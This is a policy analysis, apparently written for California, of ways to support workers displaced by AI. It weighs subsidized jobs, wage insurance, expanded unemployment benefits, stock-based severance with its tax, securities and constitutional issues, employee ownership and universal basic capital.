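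Los Angeles County tested two kinds of subsidized jobs for CalWORKs parents. Asaph Glosser, Bret Barden and Sonya Williams evaluated them in *Testing Two Subsidized Employment Approaches for Recipients of Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2016). The county offered jobs at nonprofits and public agencies to one randomly chosen group, with the government paying the full wage. Another group was offered jobs at private companies, which had to start paying part of the wage after two months. In the first year, both groups worked and earned more than a third group that received neither offer, but much of the gain came from the subsidized jobs themselves.

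Danielle Cummings and Dan Bloom found a similar pattern across 13 programs, including ones in Los Angeles and San Francisco, in *Can Subsidized Employment Programs Help Disadvantaged Job Seekers?* (2020). Most programs raised employment and earnings in the first year, when many participants were in subsidized jobs, but fewer had lasting effects. The participants were mostly people who had trouble finding work, such as welfare recipients and people leaving prison. A temporary job may help someone with eight years at one employer less, because they already have a work history.

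Subsidized jobs could do more for people who have never been hired, because workers don't need past wages or a past employer to qualify. But work experience alone may not be enough. Alexander Gelber, Adam Isen and Judd Kessler studied New York City's summer jobs program for young people in *The Effects of Youth Employment* (2016). The city chose participants by lottery, so the economists could compare winners with losers. Winners earned more than losers in the year of the program but slightly less over the next three years. The program also had a major benefit outside of careers, reducing deaths and imprisonment.

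A six-month subsidized job of 30 hours a week at $20 an hour costs $15,600 in wages per person, compared with at most $11,700 for unemployment insurance. The public benefits if the person does useful work. But if a private company would have hired someone anyway, the subsidy mostly saves the company money. California could reduce that risk by paying part of the subsidy only after the employer keeps the person on at full wages.

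### Wage insurance

Wage insurance helps workers whose unemployment benefits have stopped but whose new jobs pay less than their old ones. It temporarily covers part of the difference. If a worker used to earn *w₀* and now earns a lower wage *w*, their total pay is *w + φ(w₀ − w)*, where *φ* is the share of the gap that the program covers (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*).

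If the worker who earned $1,500 a week takes a job at $900 a week and the program covers half of the $600 gap, the worker receives an extra $300 a week, for a total of $1,200. Over two years, the payments would add up to $31,200. The federal program that the economists studied capped payments at $10,000, which this worker would reach after about 33 weeks.

The program was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped people who lost jobs because of foreign competition until it ended in 2022. It covered half the gap for up to two years for workers aged 50 or older whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. The $900 job would qualify because it pays $46,800 a year, but a worker who took a job at $1,000 a week, or $52,000 a year, would lose the entire subsidy. A California program could avoid this problem by reducing payments gradually as the new wage rises.

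### The evidence from workers aged 50

Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared displaced workers just below and just above 50, using records for 76,500 people at about 1,000 companies. People of 49 and 50 should have similar job prospects, so a sudden difference at 50 is likely to reflect the program. But federal disability benefits, which can discourage work, also become easier to qualify for at 50, so the economists measured the same age difference among workers whose applications for trade assistance were denied, and subtracted it.

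They found that eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The difference faded to zero after four years. By then, eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the subsidies, than workers just too young to qualify, who had earned $68,630 on average. Eligible workers had also spent about 16 fewer weeks out of work.

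In theory, wage insurance encourages people to search harder and accept lower-paid jobs sooner, which could trap them in bad jobs. It also weakens the reward for finding a better job, since each extra dollar of wages reduces the subsidy by 50 cents. The economists found no evidence of lower wages in the new jobs, and most of the gain in earnings came from returning to work sooner. However, eligible workers were no more likely to change industries, so people whose occupations are shrinking may also need training.

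The younger workers in the comparison could receive extended unemployment benefits if they attended training, while the older ones could choose wage insurance instead. The economists varied the generosity of unemployment benefits in a model of job search and concluded that the results did not depend on this alternative to wage insurance. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and training might have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

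Program rules can easily keep people out, as they did in Canada and Germany. Canada tested a subsidy that covered 75% of the gap between workers' old and new pay, but they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few received it. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting the new job, and participation stayed low even after researchers told eligible people about the program. Hyman and colleagues attribute the weak or uncertain results in both countries partly to these barriers.

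### Could California afford wage insurance?

The American study found that wage insurance paid for itself because workers paid more tax and drew fewer benefits. That may not hold for a state program, because California would pay all the subsidies while much of the additional income and payroll tax would go to the federal government. But the average recipient claimed only about $5,600, and the unemployment fund would save $5,850 if wage insurance got someone back to work 13 weeks sooner while they were still eligible for $450 a week.

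A large program could also affect wages and other job seekers. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for the federal program, and employers did not know who they were. If most displaced workers in California were eligible, some companies might offer lower wages and let the state make up part of the difference. Eligible workers might also take jobs that other unemployed people would have filled.

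The federal program also shows what is involved in tying aid to the cause of a layoff. Workers or their representatives had to petition the Labor Department, and investigators decided whether trade had led to the layoff. The department approved about 61% of petitions. Investigators could demand confidential company records, but Hyman and colleagues note that separating the effects of trade from those of technology and automation still took considerable judgment. Investigators would have to make the same distinction to decide whether AI had caused a layoff.

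Wage insurance does not help people who cannot find a job, or first-time job seekers, who have no previous wage to insure. Contractors would be difficult to cover because their income varies and employers do not report it as wages. Of these four options, wage insurance still has the best evidence of helping experienced displaced workers return to work. LWDA has good reason to consider it even though the order does not name it. A trial that included people under 50 would show whether the results apply to the younger workers whom AI may affect most.

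### Proposals tied to AI

The most detailed federal proposal would improve unemployment insurance for everyone. On October 23, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats, then in the minority, introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*. By January 2028, states would have to replace 75% of wages, up to a cap of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage, and provide at least 26 weeks of benefits.

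If California's average weekly wage were $1,700, its maximum benefit would have to be at least $1,133. The worker who earned $1,500 a week would get $1,125 a week, two and a half times today's benefit. State employer taxes finance regular benefits, so California would need a much larger tax to pay for this unless Congress covered the cost.

Under Wyden's bill, benefits could last up to 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5%, Blake reported. That trigger makes sense for a recession, but AI layoffs concentrated in a few occupations or places might not set it off. A programmer in the Bay Area, where the state's tracker showed a lasting rise in claims, could run out of benefits while statewide unemployment stayed low. Lawmakers could instead extend benefits when claims rise in a region or occupation, though the tracker would need to be reliable enough to determine who gets paid.

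The bill also includes a jobseeker allowance and "transition wages" for retraining. A 2025 version would have paid the allowance to unemployed people outside the regular system, including the self-employed and people entering the workforce, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Bennet (2025). Of these proposals, the allowance comes closest to providing an income for both the freelance translator and the graduate who cannot find a first job. The government would have to verify, without an employer's records, that applicants were out of work, which was difficult during the pandemic.

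The bills differ on whether AI companies should pay. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) paired the unemployment bill with a call for "fair contributions from data centers." Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax the industry and create an AI Horizon Fund. Supporters quoted in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) said it would finance job training, paid work that leads to a credential and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs.

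The main weakness of a tax on AI companies is that revenue might not rise when job losses do, especially if profits fell in a recession. A fund that saved money in good years would help. California's order mentions directing part of AI companies' revenue to "beneficial deployments of AI," but not to income for people out of work.

Researchers disagree about how much unemployment insurance can do. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason." Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* also supports higher and longer benefits, but argues that the program was not designed for large, prolonged disruptions or for retraining. Both favor fixing the program, and California needs to do so before mass unemployment starts, because the Legislative Analyst's Office expects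 the state to enter the next recession in debt and with little or no reserve.

Many eligible people also never claim benefits. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run jobless benefits and retraining. A union would have a reason to help people apply, whereas an employer often benefits if they do not. Unions in several European countries, including Denmark and Sweden, already help administer unemployment funds. Most workers in California have no union, so the state would first have to decide which organization would serve whom and how to protect people who did not want to join.

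## Could companies be required to give displaced workers stock?

Governor Newsom's order only asks California's Labor and Workforce Development Agency to review company stock as one form of support for displaced workers. It does not require any company to provide it. In May 2026, the Ukrainian outlet Minfin reported that companies could have to give displaced workers a share of their stock, which overstates the order. Searches in early December did not turn up the article, so its exact wording is unconfirmed.

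California might someday require companies to give displaced workers stock, but this is speculative. The state would have to decide which workers get shares, how to value them and what to do about companies whose shares are hard to sell. A stock requirement would also raise legal problems that cash severance does not.

### How a review could become a requirement

In paragraph 9 of the order, which is about encouraging AI that serves the public good, Newsom invites recommendations on "voluntary or mandatory programs" that redirect part of AI companies' revenue. The paragraph on severance and stock does not mention mandatory programs, though LWDA could still recommend one.

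Early English coverage may explain Minfin's reading. On the day of the signing, the San Diego broadcaster KPBS carried CalMatters' *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways* (2026), which listed stock compensation among the things the order "calls for." In another CalMatters version of the story, the order calls for "the study of" stock compensation. Someone translating the KPBS copy could reasonably conclude that Newsom wanted workers to receive stock, though nothing shows that Minfin relied on that copy.

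Other descriptions also went further than the order. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg wrote that agencies must "consider required severance, equity, and job training." ABC7 News' *CA eyes AI regulation as Newsom orders new workforce protections* described "early steps toward giving workers a financial stake in their companies." By contrast, The New York Times' *California’s Governor Signs A.I. Order Aimed at Protecting Workers* (2026) presented the order as exploratory and mentioned no stock requirement for employers.

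Under the process the order sets up, LWDA would make a recommendation, the Legislature would pass a bill and the governor would sign it. *California Governor Aims to Soften AI's Impact on Workers* (2026), by the employer-side law firm Fisher Phillips, suggests that legislation could follow quickly in 2027 if the agency recommends minimum compensation for displaced workers. Legislators could also act without a recommendation, as they did on layoff notices. Either way, Becerra would almost certainly decide whether to sign the bill.

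### Letting unvested shares vest

The simplest design would let laid-off workers keep some or all of the shares their employer has already promised them. Suppose a programmer received $80,000 in restricted stock units (RSUs) that vest in equal quarterly amounts over four years. If the company lays the programmer off after two years, $40,000 is still unvested. A law could require the company to deliver all of that unvested stock, or only the $10,000 due to vest in the next six months.

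California companies can generally take back unvested shares. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court rejected a wage claim from a stockbroker who resigned before his restricted stock vested. The court reasoned that he had not earned the shares because he left before the end of the period he had agreed to stay. The Legislature could write a different rule for people who were willing to stay but lost their jobs.

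The case for such a rule is strongest when a worker is close to a vesting date. If $20,000 of stock vests once a year and a worker is laid off after 11 months, the worker typically loses all of it. A proportional rule would give the worker eleven-twelfths, or $18,333. It would also remove any incentive for a company to schedule layoffs just before a vesting date.

Full vesting would, oddly, favor newer employees. A programmer hired six months ago might have the whole $80,000 still unvested and receive all of it, while a colleague hired on the same terms three and a half years ago would receive only the remaining $10,000. Severance based on length of service favors longer-serving employees, so a state that wanted to help both groups could combine it with some early vesting.

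Early vesting would not help the many workers who never received shares. A company could also respond to the law by offering less stock or paying more in cash, which would leave workers with a smaller stake in the company while they still worked there.

### Granting new shares as severance

A law could instead require the company to give every displaced worker new shares. If a company worth $10 billion gave 1,000 laid-off workers $20,000 each in stock, the total would be $20 million, or 0.2% of the company's value.

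Existing shareholders bear this cost through dilution, because each old share now represents a slightly smaller part of the company. If the company has 100 million shares at $100 each and issues 200,000 more, the share price drops to about $99.80, other things equal. An investor with $1 million in the company loses about $2,000.

The same $20,000 grant per worker would require a struggling retail chain worth $50 million to hand over 40% of its ownership if it laid off 1,000 people. Legislators could instead set the requirement as a percentage of the company's value, but 0.2% of this retailer is $100,000, or $100 per worker. No single formula gives workers a useful amount at both companies without a heavy cost to the weaker one.

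The worker also bears the risk that the share price will fall. Each $20,000 award would be worth $12,000 if the stock dropped by 40% before anyone sold, or $40,000 if the price doubled. Someone who needs the money for next month's rent cannot wait for a recovery, so people with savings would be more likely to benefit from the stock than people without them.

Legislators would have to choose a date for pricing the stock. Using the price before the layoff announcement would let workers share in any jump that follows, such as the sharp rise in Block's shares after Jack Dorsey announced its layoffs in February 2026. An average over several weeks would be harder to manipulate than the price on one day.

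### Paying shares into a fund

The company could also put the $20 million in shares into a fund that supports displaced workers. General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy is a partial precedent. A trust that pays for retired autoworkers' health care accepted 17.5% of the new company's common stock, along with other securities, in place of cash the company owed it. The union negotiated that exchange to settle an existing debt, whereas California would be creating a new one.

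A fund that collected shares from many companies would spread the risk. If ten companies each contributed shares worth the same amount, and one company's stock fell by 40% while the others did not change, the fund would lose 4% of its value. A worker due $20,000 would lose $800, compared with $8,000 if the worker held only that company's stock.

The fund could also help people whose employers had no valuable stock to give, such as staff at the struggling retailer. It could pay contractors or graduates too, if the Legislature chose to include them. But covering each extra group would leave less money for the people whose employers contributed, unless the state raised more.

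Somebody would have to decide when the fund sells its shares and how it votes them. If California ran the fund, the state would become a part owner of companies it also regulates and taxes. Selling the shares immediately would avoid most of that conflict and provide cash for benefits, but it would also make the program much like a tax paid in stock. A compulsory payment to a state fund would probably count as a tax under California's constitution, so the bill would need a two-thirds vote in each house.

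The table compares these designs for the programmer, two years into the grant, and for a customer support worker at the same $10 billion company who never received stock. The amounts are before tax.

| Design | Programmer | Support worker |
|---|---|---|
| Most companies' usual rule | $0 | $0 |
| Shares due in the next six months vest | $10,000 | $0 |
| All unvested shares vest | $40,000 | $0 |
| New grant of $20,000 each | $20,000 | $20,000 |
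| Equal payments from a $20 million fund | $20,000 | $20,000 |

### What companies have done with equity in layoffs

Companies already let some laid-off workers receive shares that vest after the layoff. At Block, Dorsey promised laid-off staff 20 weeks' salary plus a week for each year of service, and equity that would vest through the end of May 2026, about three months after the layoffs. An employee whose shares vest once a year, in June, would therefore get no extra shares.

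Meta offered nothing for RSUs due to vest after the termination date. The layoffs took effect in California on July 22, and Meta's stock typically vests in the middle of February, May, August and November. Most of the laid-off California employees therefore probably received no shares for their final nine weeks on the payroll, and they missed the August vesting date by less than a month.

When Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, its public message to staff listed severance pay, help finding work and health insurance, but not equity. Individual agreements may have included more.

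Some earlier packages went further. In January 2023, Microsoft offered eligible US employees six months of continued vesting. Airbnb, which cut about a quarter of its staff in 2020, waived the rule that new employees must stay a year before any shares vest. Both companies had reason to be generous because they wanted departing workers to release legal claims and future recruits to trust their stock offers.

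Executives often have stronger protection because they negotiate it before they start. Their contracts may let shares vest early if the company dismisses them without cause, particularly after a takeover. So companies already know how to administer early vesting, but junior employees rarely have the bargaining power to negotiate it.

All these examples involve technology companies that already gave stock to much of their workforce, and in each case the worker kept some of the stock the company had already promised. They are weak evidence of how an insurer or a supermarket would meet a requirement to give new shares to people who had never owned any.

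### Shares that workers cannot sell

The workers most directly affected by a stock requirement could include employees of AI companies. According to the order's preamble, 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. Shares in a private company do not trade on a stock exchange, and employees often need the company's permission to sell them. A worker might therefore hold $20,000 in stock for years without being able to use it to pay bills.

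People could even disagree about how many shares are worth $20,000. Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, which gives them special rights, while employees receive common stock. If investors last paid $10 a share but an appraiser valued the common stock at $4, a worker would receive 2,000 shares at the first price and 5,000 at the second.

The investors often have the right to get their money back first if another company buys the business. If they invested $400 million and the company later sells for $400 million, they can take all of it, leaving the workers nothing for their common stock, even if the company was once worth $1 billion.

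Many start-ups offer stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Workers who leave commonly have about 90 days to use them. A laid-off worker with 10,000 options at $2 each would need $20,000 in that time to buy all the shares. If the shares are worth $10 each, the worker may also owe tax on the $80,000 difference, without being able to sell shares to pay it. A law that gave laid-off workers several years to decide would help them at little immediate cost to the company, but federal law allows the most favorable tax treatment only if they buy within three months of leaving.

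Some employers have no shares, including nonprofit hospitals, public agencies and many small partnerships. Others are subsidiaries whose only shareholder is a parent company abroad. A stock law would have to exempt these employers, which would leave out many displaced workers, or let them pay cash or "phantom stock," a cash amount that rises and falls with the value of the business. Phantom stock would require regular valuations.

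### Taxes and the risk of keeping the stock

Workers generally owe income tax on free shares when they receive them, based on the value that day. A California employer would commonly withhold about $8,000 from a $20,000 stock award for federal and state income tax, Social Security and Medicare. The worker may get some of that back after filing a tax return, especially if unemployment has lowered the year's income.

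Public companies often cover the tax on a stock award by keeping some of the shares and paying the tax authorities in cash. A worker awarded $20,000 in stock then receives about $12,000 of it. If the price later falls by 40%, the worker has about $7,200 left but has paid tax on the full $20,000. The loss can offset other investment gains, but if the worker has none, it reduces taxable income by no more than $3,000 a year.

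This also means stock severance still costs the company cash. For 1,000 workers, the company would pay about $8 million to the tax authorities on their behalf, plus about $1.5 million in employer payroll taxes. It would issue about $12 million in new shares, so the dilution would be closer to 0.12% than 0.2%.

Private companies usually make restricted stock units (RSUs) vest only after the company goes public or is bought, so that workers don't owe tax on shares they cannot sell. A law requiring RSUs to vest immediately at layoff could leave a worker owing thousands of dollars in tax on shares that never become worth anything.

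Workers who receive a public company's stock can reduce the risk by selling it on the first day. Many people don't, because they expect the price to rise or never get around to selling. The risk is greatest for workers who already hold a lot of company stock. If the programmer kept the $40,000 that vested earlier and received another $20,000, a 40% fall in the share price would cost her $24,000. The support worker, with only the new grant, would lose $8,000. When Enron collapsed in 2001, its employees had more than half of their company retirement savings in Enron stock, so many lost their jobs and much of their savings at the same time.

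Stock is also worse than cash severance if the employer fails. A worker owed cash can file a claim in bankruptcy, and part of that claim may have priority. Shareholders are paid only after all creditors and usually receive nothing.

### Federal securities rules

The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies to register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission before offering or selling them, unless an exemption applies. A true gift may not count as a sale. But if a worker had to sign a release of legal claims to get the shares, the company would receive something valuable in return, so the grant could count as a sale.

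Public companies can register employee stock on a short form called S-8. For former employees, the form mainly covers options they already hold. Private companies can use an exemption called Rule 701, but only if they offered the shares while the person still worked there. A California law would therefore work better if employers made the grant before a worker's last day.

Rule 701 also limits how much stock a private company can issue, based partly on its size. Under a threshold set in 2018, a company that issues more than $10 million in a year under this rule must give the recipients financial statements and a description of the risks. The $20 million grant in the example would exceed that threshold, so a start-up that keeps its finances private would have to disclose them to the 1,000 people it was laying off.

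Federal law also exempts some exchanges of shares for existing legal claims if a government official holds a hearing and finds the terms fair. California already holds such hearings. The state could perhaps give workers a right to cash severance and let companies exchange shares for it after a hearing, but that would be slow for people who had just lost their pay.

### Companies incorporated in other states

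Many large companies in California are legally Delaware corporations. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the state where a company incorporates generally sets the rules for its directors and shareholders. Delaware law gives the board the power to issue stock up to a maximum set in the company's charter, and shareholders may have to vote to raise that maximum. Stock exchanges also generally require shareholders to approve plans that pay employees in stock.

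California has tried to apply its corporate rules to companies incorporated in other states. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), an investor relied on a California statute to demand a separate vote on a merger. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the demand because the company was incorporated in Delaware. If California ordered a Delaware company to issue shares that its board or shareholders had not approved, the company would probably cite this decision.

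The state would reply that its law concerned pay rather than corporate control. California can set a minimum wage for people who work there, wherever their employer is incorporated. That argument would be stronger if the law required an amount of compensation and let the company pay it in cash or stock, because no company would then have to issue shares against its board's wishes.

Executives usually know more than workers do about the company's prospects. If the company could choose between stock and cash, executives would have reason to pay in stock when they thought the share price was too high and in cash when they thought it was too low. Letting the worker choose would avoid this, but the company would again need shares available for anyone who asked for them.

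### Property and existing contracts

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a federal program that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop, 47% in one year, to support prices. The Court found that the government had taken the growers' property, even though they might eventually receive some money from it. The Court also rejected the argument that growers had accepted the program by choosing to sell raisins.

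A company ordered to hand over stock would compare its shares to the raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the Supreme Court held that requiring growers to give the government part of their crop was a taking. California would probably rely on *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986), which upheld a law that made employers pay a share of unfunded pensions when they left a joint pension plan. The Court treated that payment as part of a program that adjusts the benefits and burdens of economic life, not as a taking.

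It is hard to say which precedent a court would follow. Unlike the raisins in *Horne*, new shares do not exist until a company issues them. Shareholders bear the loss, which is small at 0.2%. But an order to transfer ownership looks more like a taking than an order to pay money does. Cash severance is closer to *Connolly* and to the minimum labor standards that states have long set.

Early vesting would change agreements that companies and workers have already signed. *Allied Structural Steel v. Spannaus* (1978) is an unfavorable precedent for California. A Minnesota law required certain employers that closed an office in the state to fund pensions for long-serving workers, even those whose pensions had not yet vested. When Allied closed its Minnesota office, the state billed it about $185,000. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–3 because it severely and retroactively changed the company's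 obligations under its pension plan.

California could reduce this risk by applying its rule only to stock awards that companies made after the law passed. The rule would then do little for workers in the first year or two, when most people laid off would hold older awards. The Minnesota law also covered only a narrow group of employers, so a rule for all companies that award stock might carry less risk.

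ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, is less of an obstacle to a one-time transfer of shares under a fixed formula than to a fund that holds stock and decides claims. A fund would be legally safer if the state ran it.

Legislators could avoid many of these disputes by attaching the requirement to public money. A company could agree to let its workers' shares vest early in return for a state tax credit or grant. This would be a real exchange, unlike a condition on doing business in California. But companies that did not want to share stock could turn the money down.

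### Do displaced workers deserve a share of the gains?

Supporters of stock argue that workers helped create the value that the company keeps after they leave. A claims processor who corrects a system's mistakes for a year may be training it to do the job. Unlike cash severance, stock lets the worker benefit if the company grows more profitable with fewer people.

Newsom has made a broader version of this argument, in favor of a stake for everyone. "We don't need charity, we need ownership," he told reporters, according to ABC7 News. The Governor of California (2026) also presented the order as "ensuring workers share in the gains created by AI-driven productivity." In a speech that week, Newsom predicted that businesses would "make a fortune" and complained that the tax system taxes jobs while subsidizing automation, The New York Times reported.

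The argument supports giving workers something, but it does not show that the payment should be in stock. Suppose the company in the example saves $78 million a year in wages by laying off 1,000 people, and $50 million is left after taxes and software costs. If investors value the company at 15 times its annual profit, those savings add $750 million, or 7.5%, to its value. A worker who received $20,000 in shares at the old price would gain $1,500 from that increase, so the size of the award matters far more to the worker than whether it comes in cash or stock.

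The value of stock also depends on things unrelated to a worker's layoff, such as interest rates, lawsuits or a new product. A worker whose job AI replaced might therefore gain less from their shares than one laid off because their employer had a bad year.

Cash severance is simpler than stock for everyone. If a public company pays $20,000 in cash, workers who want its stock can buy it with what is left after tax, and the others can use the money for bills. California's Labor Code already generally requires employers to pay wages in a form that workers can turn into money on demand and without a discount, so legislators might need to make an exception for severance paid in stock.

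Existing union agreements also provide more precedent for cash than for stock. Fisher Phillips suggests that LWDA could use its review of collective bargaining to find protections that California might require of all employers. The Las Vegas casino contracts, for instance, pay cash rather than stock to workers who lose their jobs to technology.

The case for stock is strongest when a company has a high valuation and little cash. A start-up worth $2 billion may be able to give 100 workers $50,000 each in shares, or 0.25% of itself, when it could spare only $10,000 each in cash. Some workers would gladly take the risk of holding shares and others would not, so a rule that let each worker choose would suit both. The company could also promise, for a year, to buy the shares back at their original value. If the price fell by 40%, that promise would protect a worker with $50,000 in shares from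 a $20,000 loss, but the company would have to find the cash at a bad time.

A state can also require companies to share gains without requiring them to issue stock. France has done this for decades through compulsory profit-sharing at companies that regularly employ at least 50 people. Its standard formula is

½ × (profit − 5% of shareholders' capital) × (wages ÷ value added),

where profit means taxable profit minus the corporate tax on it, and value added is roughly what the company produces minus what it buys from other businesses. A company with €100 million in profit after that tax, €400 million in shareholders' capital and wages equal to half its value added would owe its workers €20 million. With 5,000 employees, that is an average of €4,000 each for the year. Workers can take the money immediately or invest it, normally for five years, and they can withdraw it early if they lose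 their job.

French workers receive this money while they are still employed, so nobody has to prove that AI caused a layoff. But the payment depends partly on wages as a share of the company's value added. If a company replaces much of its staff with software, that share shrinks, and the amount it must pay out can fall even as profits rise. California would need to change that part of the formula if it wanted workers to share in gains from automation.

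A proportional vesting rule looks like the most practical stock requirement. Workers would receive stock for the work they had already done toward their next vesting date, and companies could administer the rule with records they already keep. It should apply to new awards at public companies, where workers can sell the shares to cover the tax. The customer support worker would get nothing from this rule and would need cash severance instead.

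## Could wider ownership of companies and capital help people who lose their jobs?

The customer support worker would be better off after a layoff if they had built up a stake in the company, or if every Californian owned part of a large investment fund. Newsom's order covers employee-owned companies but not a stake for every resident, though he has promoted that second idea in speeches.

Workers who are granted stock at layoff receive it because they lost their jobs. Workers at an employee-owned company accumulate shares while they work there, so long-serving workers have more than new ones. A stake given to residents would not depend on having a job.

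### How an employee stock ownership plan works

An employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, is a retirement plan that mainly holds the employer's own shares. Louis Kelso, a San Francisco lawyer, created the first one in 1956 so that employees of a Palo Alto newspaper company could buy the company from its owners. Kelso expected machines to do more of the work over time, and argued that people would need income from capital as well as wages.

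Workers normally pay nothing for their shares. Suppose the founder of the 400-person company in the earlier example sells it for $40 million. The company sets up a trust, which borrows the money and buys the founder's shares. Each year for ten years, the company gives the trust $4 million plus interest to repay the loan, and each repayment releases a tenth of the shares into the workers' accounts. A worker on average pay gets shares worth about $10,000 a year at the original price, though the shares are often worth less at first because the company has a large debt.

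Workers usually have to stay three years to own the account in full, or six if they gain ownership gradually. Federal tax rules make an exception for some large layoffs. If a company lays off at least a fifth of the plan's members, the government generally presumes that it has partly ended the plan, and the affected workers then own their accounts in full. Cutting 60 of 400 jobs, or 15%, would normally fall short of that threshold.

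A private company has to buy back a departing worker's shares at an appraised price, but it can take years to do so. Retirees must start receiving their money within about a year, but a company that lays someone off in 2027 can usually postpone the first payment until 2033 and then spread the money over five years. It can sometimes wait longer if it is still repaying the loan that financed the shares. Workers under 59½ who spend the money, rather than move it to another retirement account, often owe a 10% penalty on top of income tax. California could not simply order faster payments, because ERISA, a federal law, governs these plans.

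Workers can also lose their jobs and the value of their shares at the same time. United Airlines employees accepted pay cuts in 1994 in return for 55% of the company. United cut about 20,000 jobs after the September 2001 attacks and filed for bankruptcy the next year, which left the stock nearly worthless.

### How a cooperative differs

In a worker cooperative, each member normally buys one share and has one vote in electing the board, regardless of pay. An ESOP gives workers much less control. A trustee usually votes the shares, and workers at private companies vote only on major decisions such as a merger or a sale of the business, not on layoffs.

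Cooperatives divide profits by how much each member worked, and often keep part of each member's share in an account under that member's name. People who leave get back what they paid to join plus their account balance, often over several years. Someone who paid $5,000 to join and built up $2,000 a year for eight years would be due $21,000.

A large group of cooperatives can sometimes also offer workers another job. When the appliance maker Fagor failed in 2013, its parent group, Spain's Mondragon, moved many of Fagor's worker-members to other cooperatives or into early retirement. Fagor employees who were not members had no right to this help.

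### Do employee-owned companies lay off fewer people?

Companies with employee ownership probably cut fewer jobs when the economy weakens. *How Did Employee Ownership Firms Weather the Last Two Recessions?* (2017), by Fidan Ana Kurtulus and Douglas Kruse, found this pattern among American public companies between 1999 and 2011.

Cooperatives tend to cut pay rather than jobs. John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi compared Italian cooperatives with conventional companies in *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (2006). Employment was steadier in the cooperatives, but wages were 14% lower on average and varied more.

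Sharing a pay cut works best in a temporary slump. If customers switch to AI and a translation cooperative permanently loses a fifth of its work, its members have to keep accepting lower pay, find other business or lay people off. But if the cooperative itself uses AI to do the same work in less time, the members keep the savings. They could shorten everyone's hours without cutting pay, which a conventional company has little reason to do.

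Employee owners also tend to be wealthier. In *Employee Ownership and Economic Well-Being* (2017), Nancy Wiefek of the National Center for Employee Ownership, which promotes the practice, looked at workers aged 28 to 34. Median household wealth was 92% higher among employee owners than among non-owners.

Employee-owned companies differ from others to begin with, so ownership may not explain all of these results. Banks rarely lend money to buy a failing business, so companies with ESOPs tend to be healthy from the start. They may also have had better managers, or workers who already planned to stay. Researchers can adjust for a company's size and industry but not fully for differences like these. Making a struggling call center employee-owned would not necessarily save its jobs.

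### What California and Colorado do to encourage it

Paragraph 10 of the California Governor's order directs GO-Biz, the state's business office, and its Office of the Small Business Advocate to evaluate ways to expand worker ownership and, "where appropriate," support them. This includes looking for regulations that hinder worker ownership and studying how other states help companies become employee-owned. The paragraph is about workers building wealth as productivity rises, and it does not mention people who have lost their jobs.

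California already had an employee ownership program. The California Employee Ownership Act of 2022 created an Employee Ownership Hub within GO-Biz to tell business owners about selling to their staff and direct them to advisers. The hub does not buy companies or pay workers.

Colorado also offers tax credits. When it introduced them in 2022, they covered half the cost of converting a company, up to $100,000 for an ESOP and $25,000 for a cooperative, and the state later expanded them. The credits help pay lawyers' and appraisers' fees, which can deter a small company from converting. For the 400-person company, $100,000 comes to $250 per worker, and none of it goes into the workers' accounts.

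Programs like these mostly reach private companies whose owners want to sell. They could preserve jobs at a local manufacturer whose founder is retiring, but they would not have helped the people Meta laid off in May.

### Universal basic capital

Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes universal basic capital from a sovereign wealth fund. Under universal basic capital, people own the assets themselves, perhaps with limits on selling them, while in a sovereign wealth fund the government owns the assets and distributes the income. Politicians often use the terms interchangeably.

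The idea's main promoter in California is the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank. Its founder, the investor Nicolas Berggruen, and its co-founder Nathan Gardels argue that AI will shift income from workers to the owners of the machines. Their *Universal Basic Capital* notes that the richest 10% of Americans owned 93% of all equity by 2024. They want to spread ownership in advance instead of taxing the owners later, and dismiss universal basic income as a "redistributive handout."

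This contrast is overstated, because somebody has to supply the capital. Berggruen and Gardels cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings, and they accept that the government would have to provide the initial money. It would do so by raising taxes or taking shares from companies, and both are redistribution. The difference is that a fund can keep paying people after the original tax ends.

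Newsom proposed a version of this, a "data dividend", in 2019 and asked the institute to work out the details. The institute hired a consulting firm led by a former state finance director. The firm modeled a 1% tax on California revenue from activities that depend heavily on personal data, such as targeted advertising, at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Based on 2021 data, the tax would have raised $434 million a year, or about $11 per Californian. Berggruen and Gardels expect that it would raise much more today, but warn that companies might leave a state that acted alone.

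Three of the institute's associates, State Senator Bob Hertzberg, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Snap chief executive Evan Spiegel, later suggested using California's post-pandemic budget surplus. Companies could have added shares in return for a tax benefit, according to the Berggruen Institute. The surplus soon turned into a deficit.

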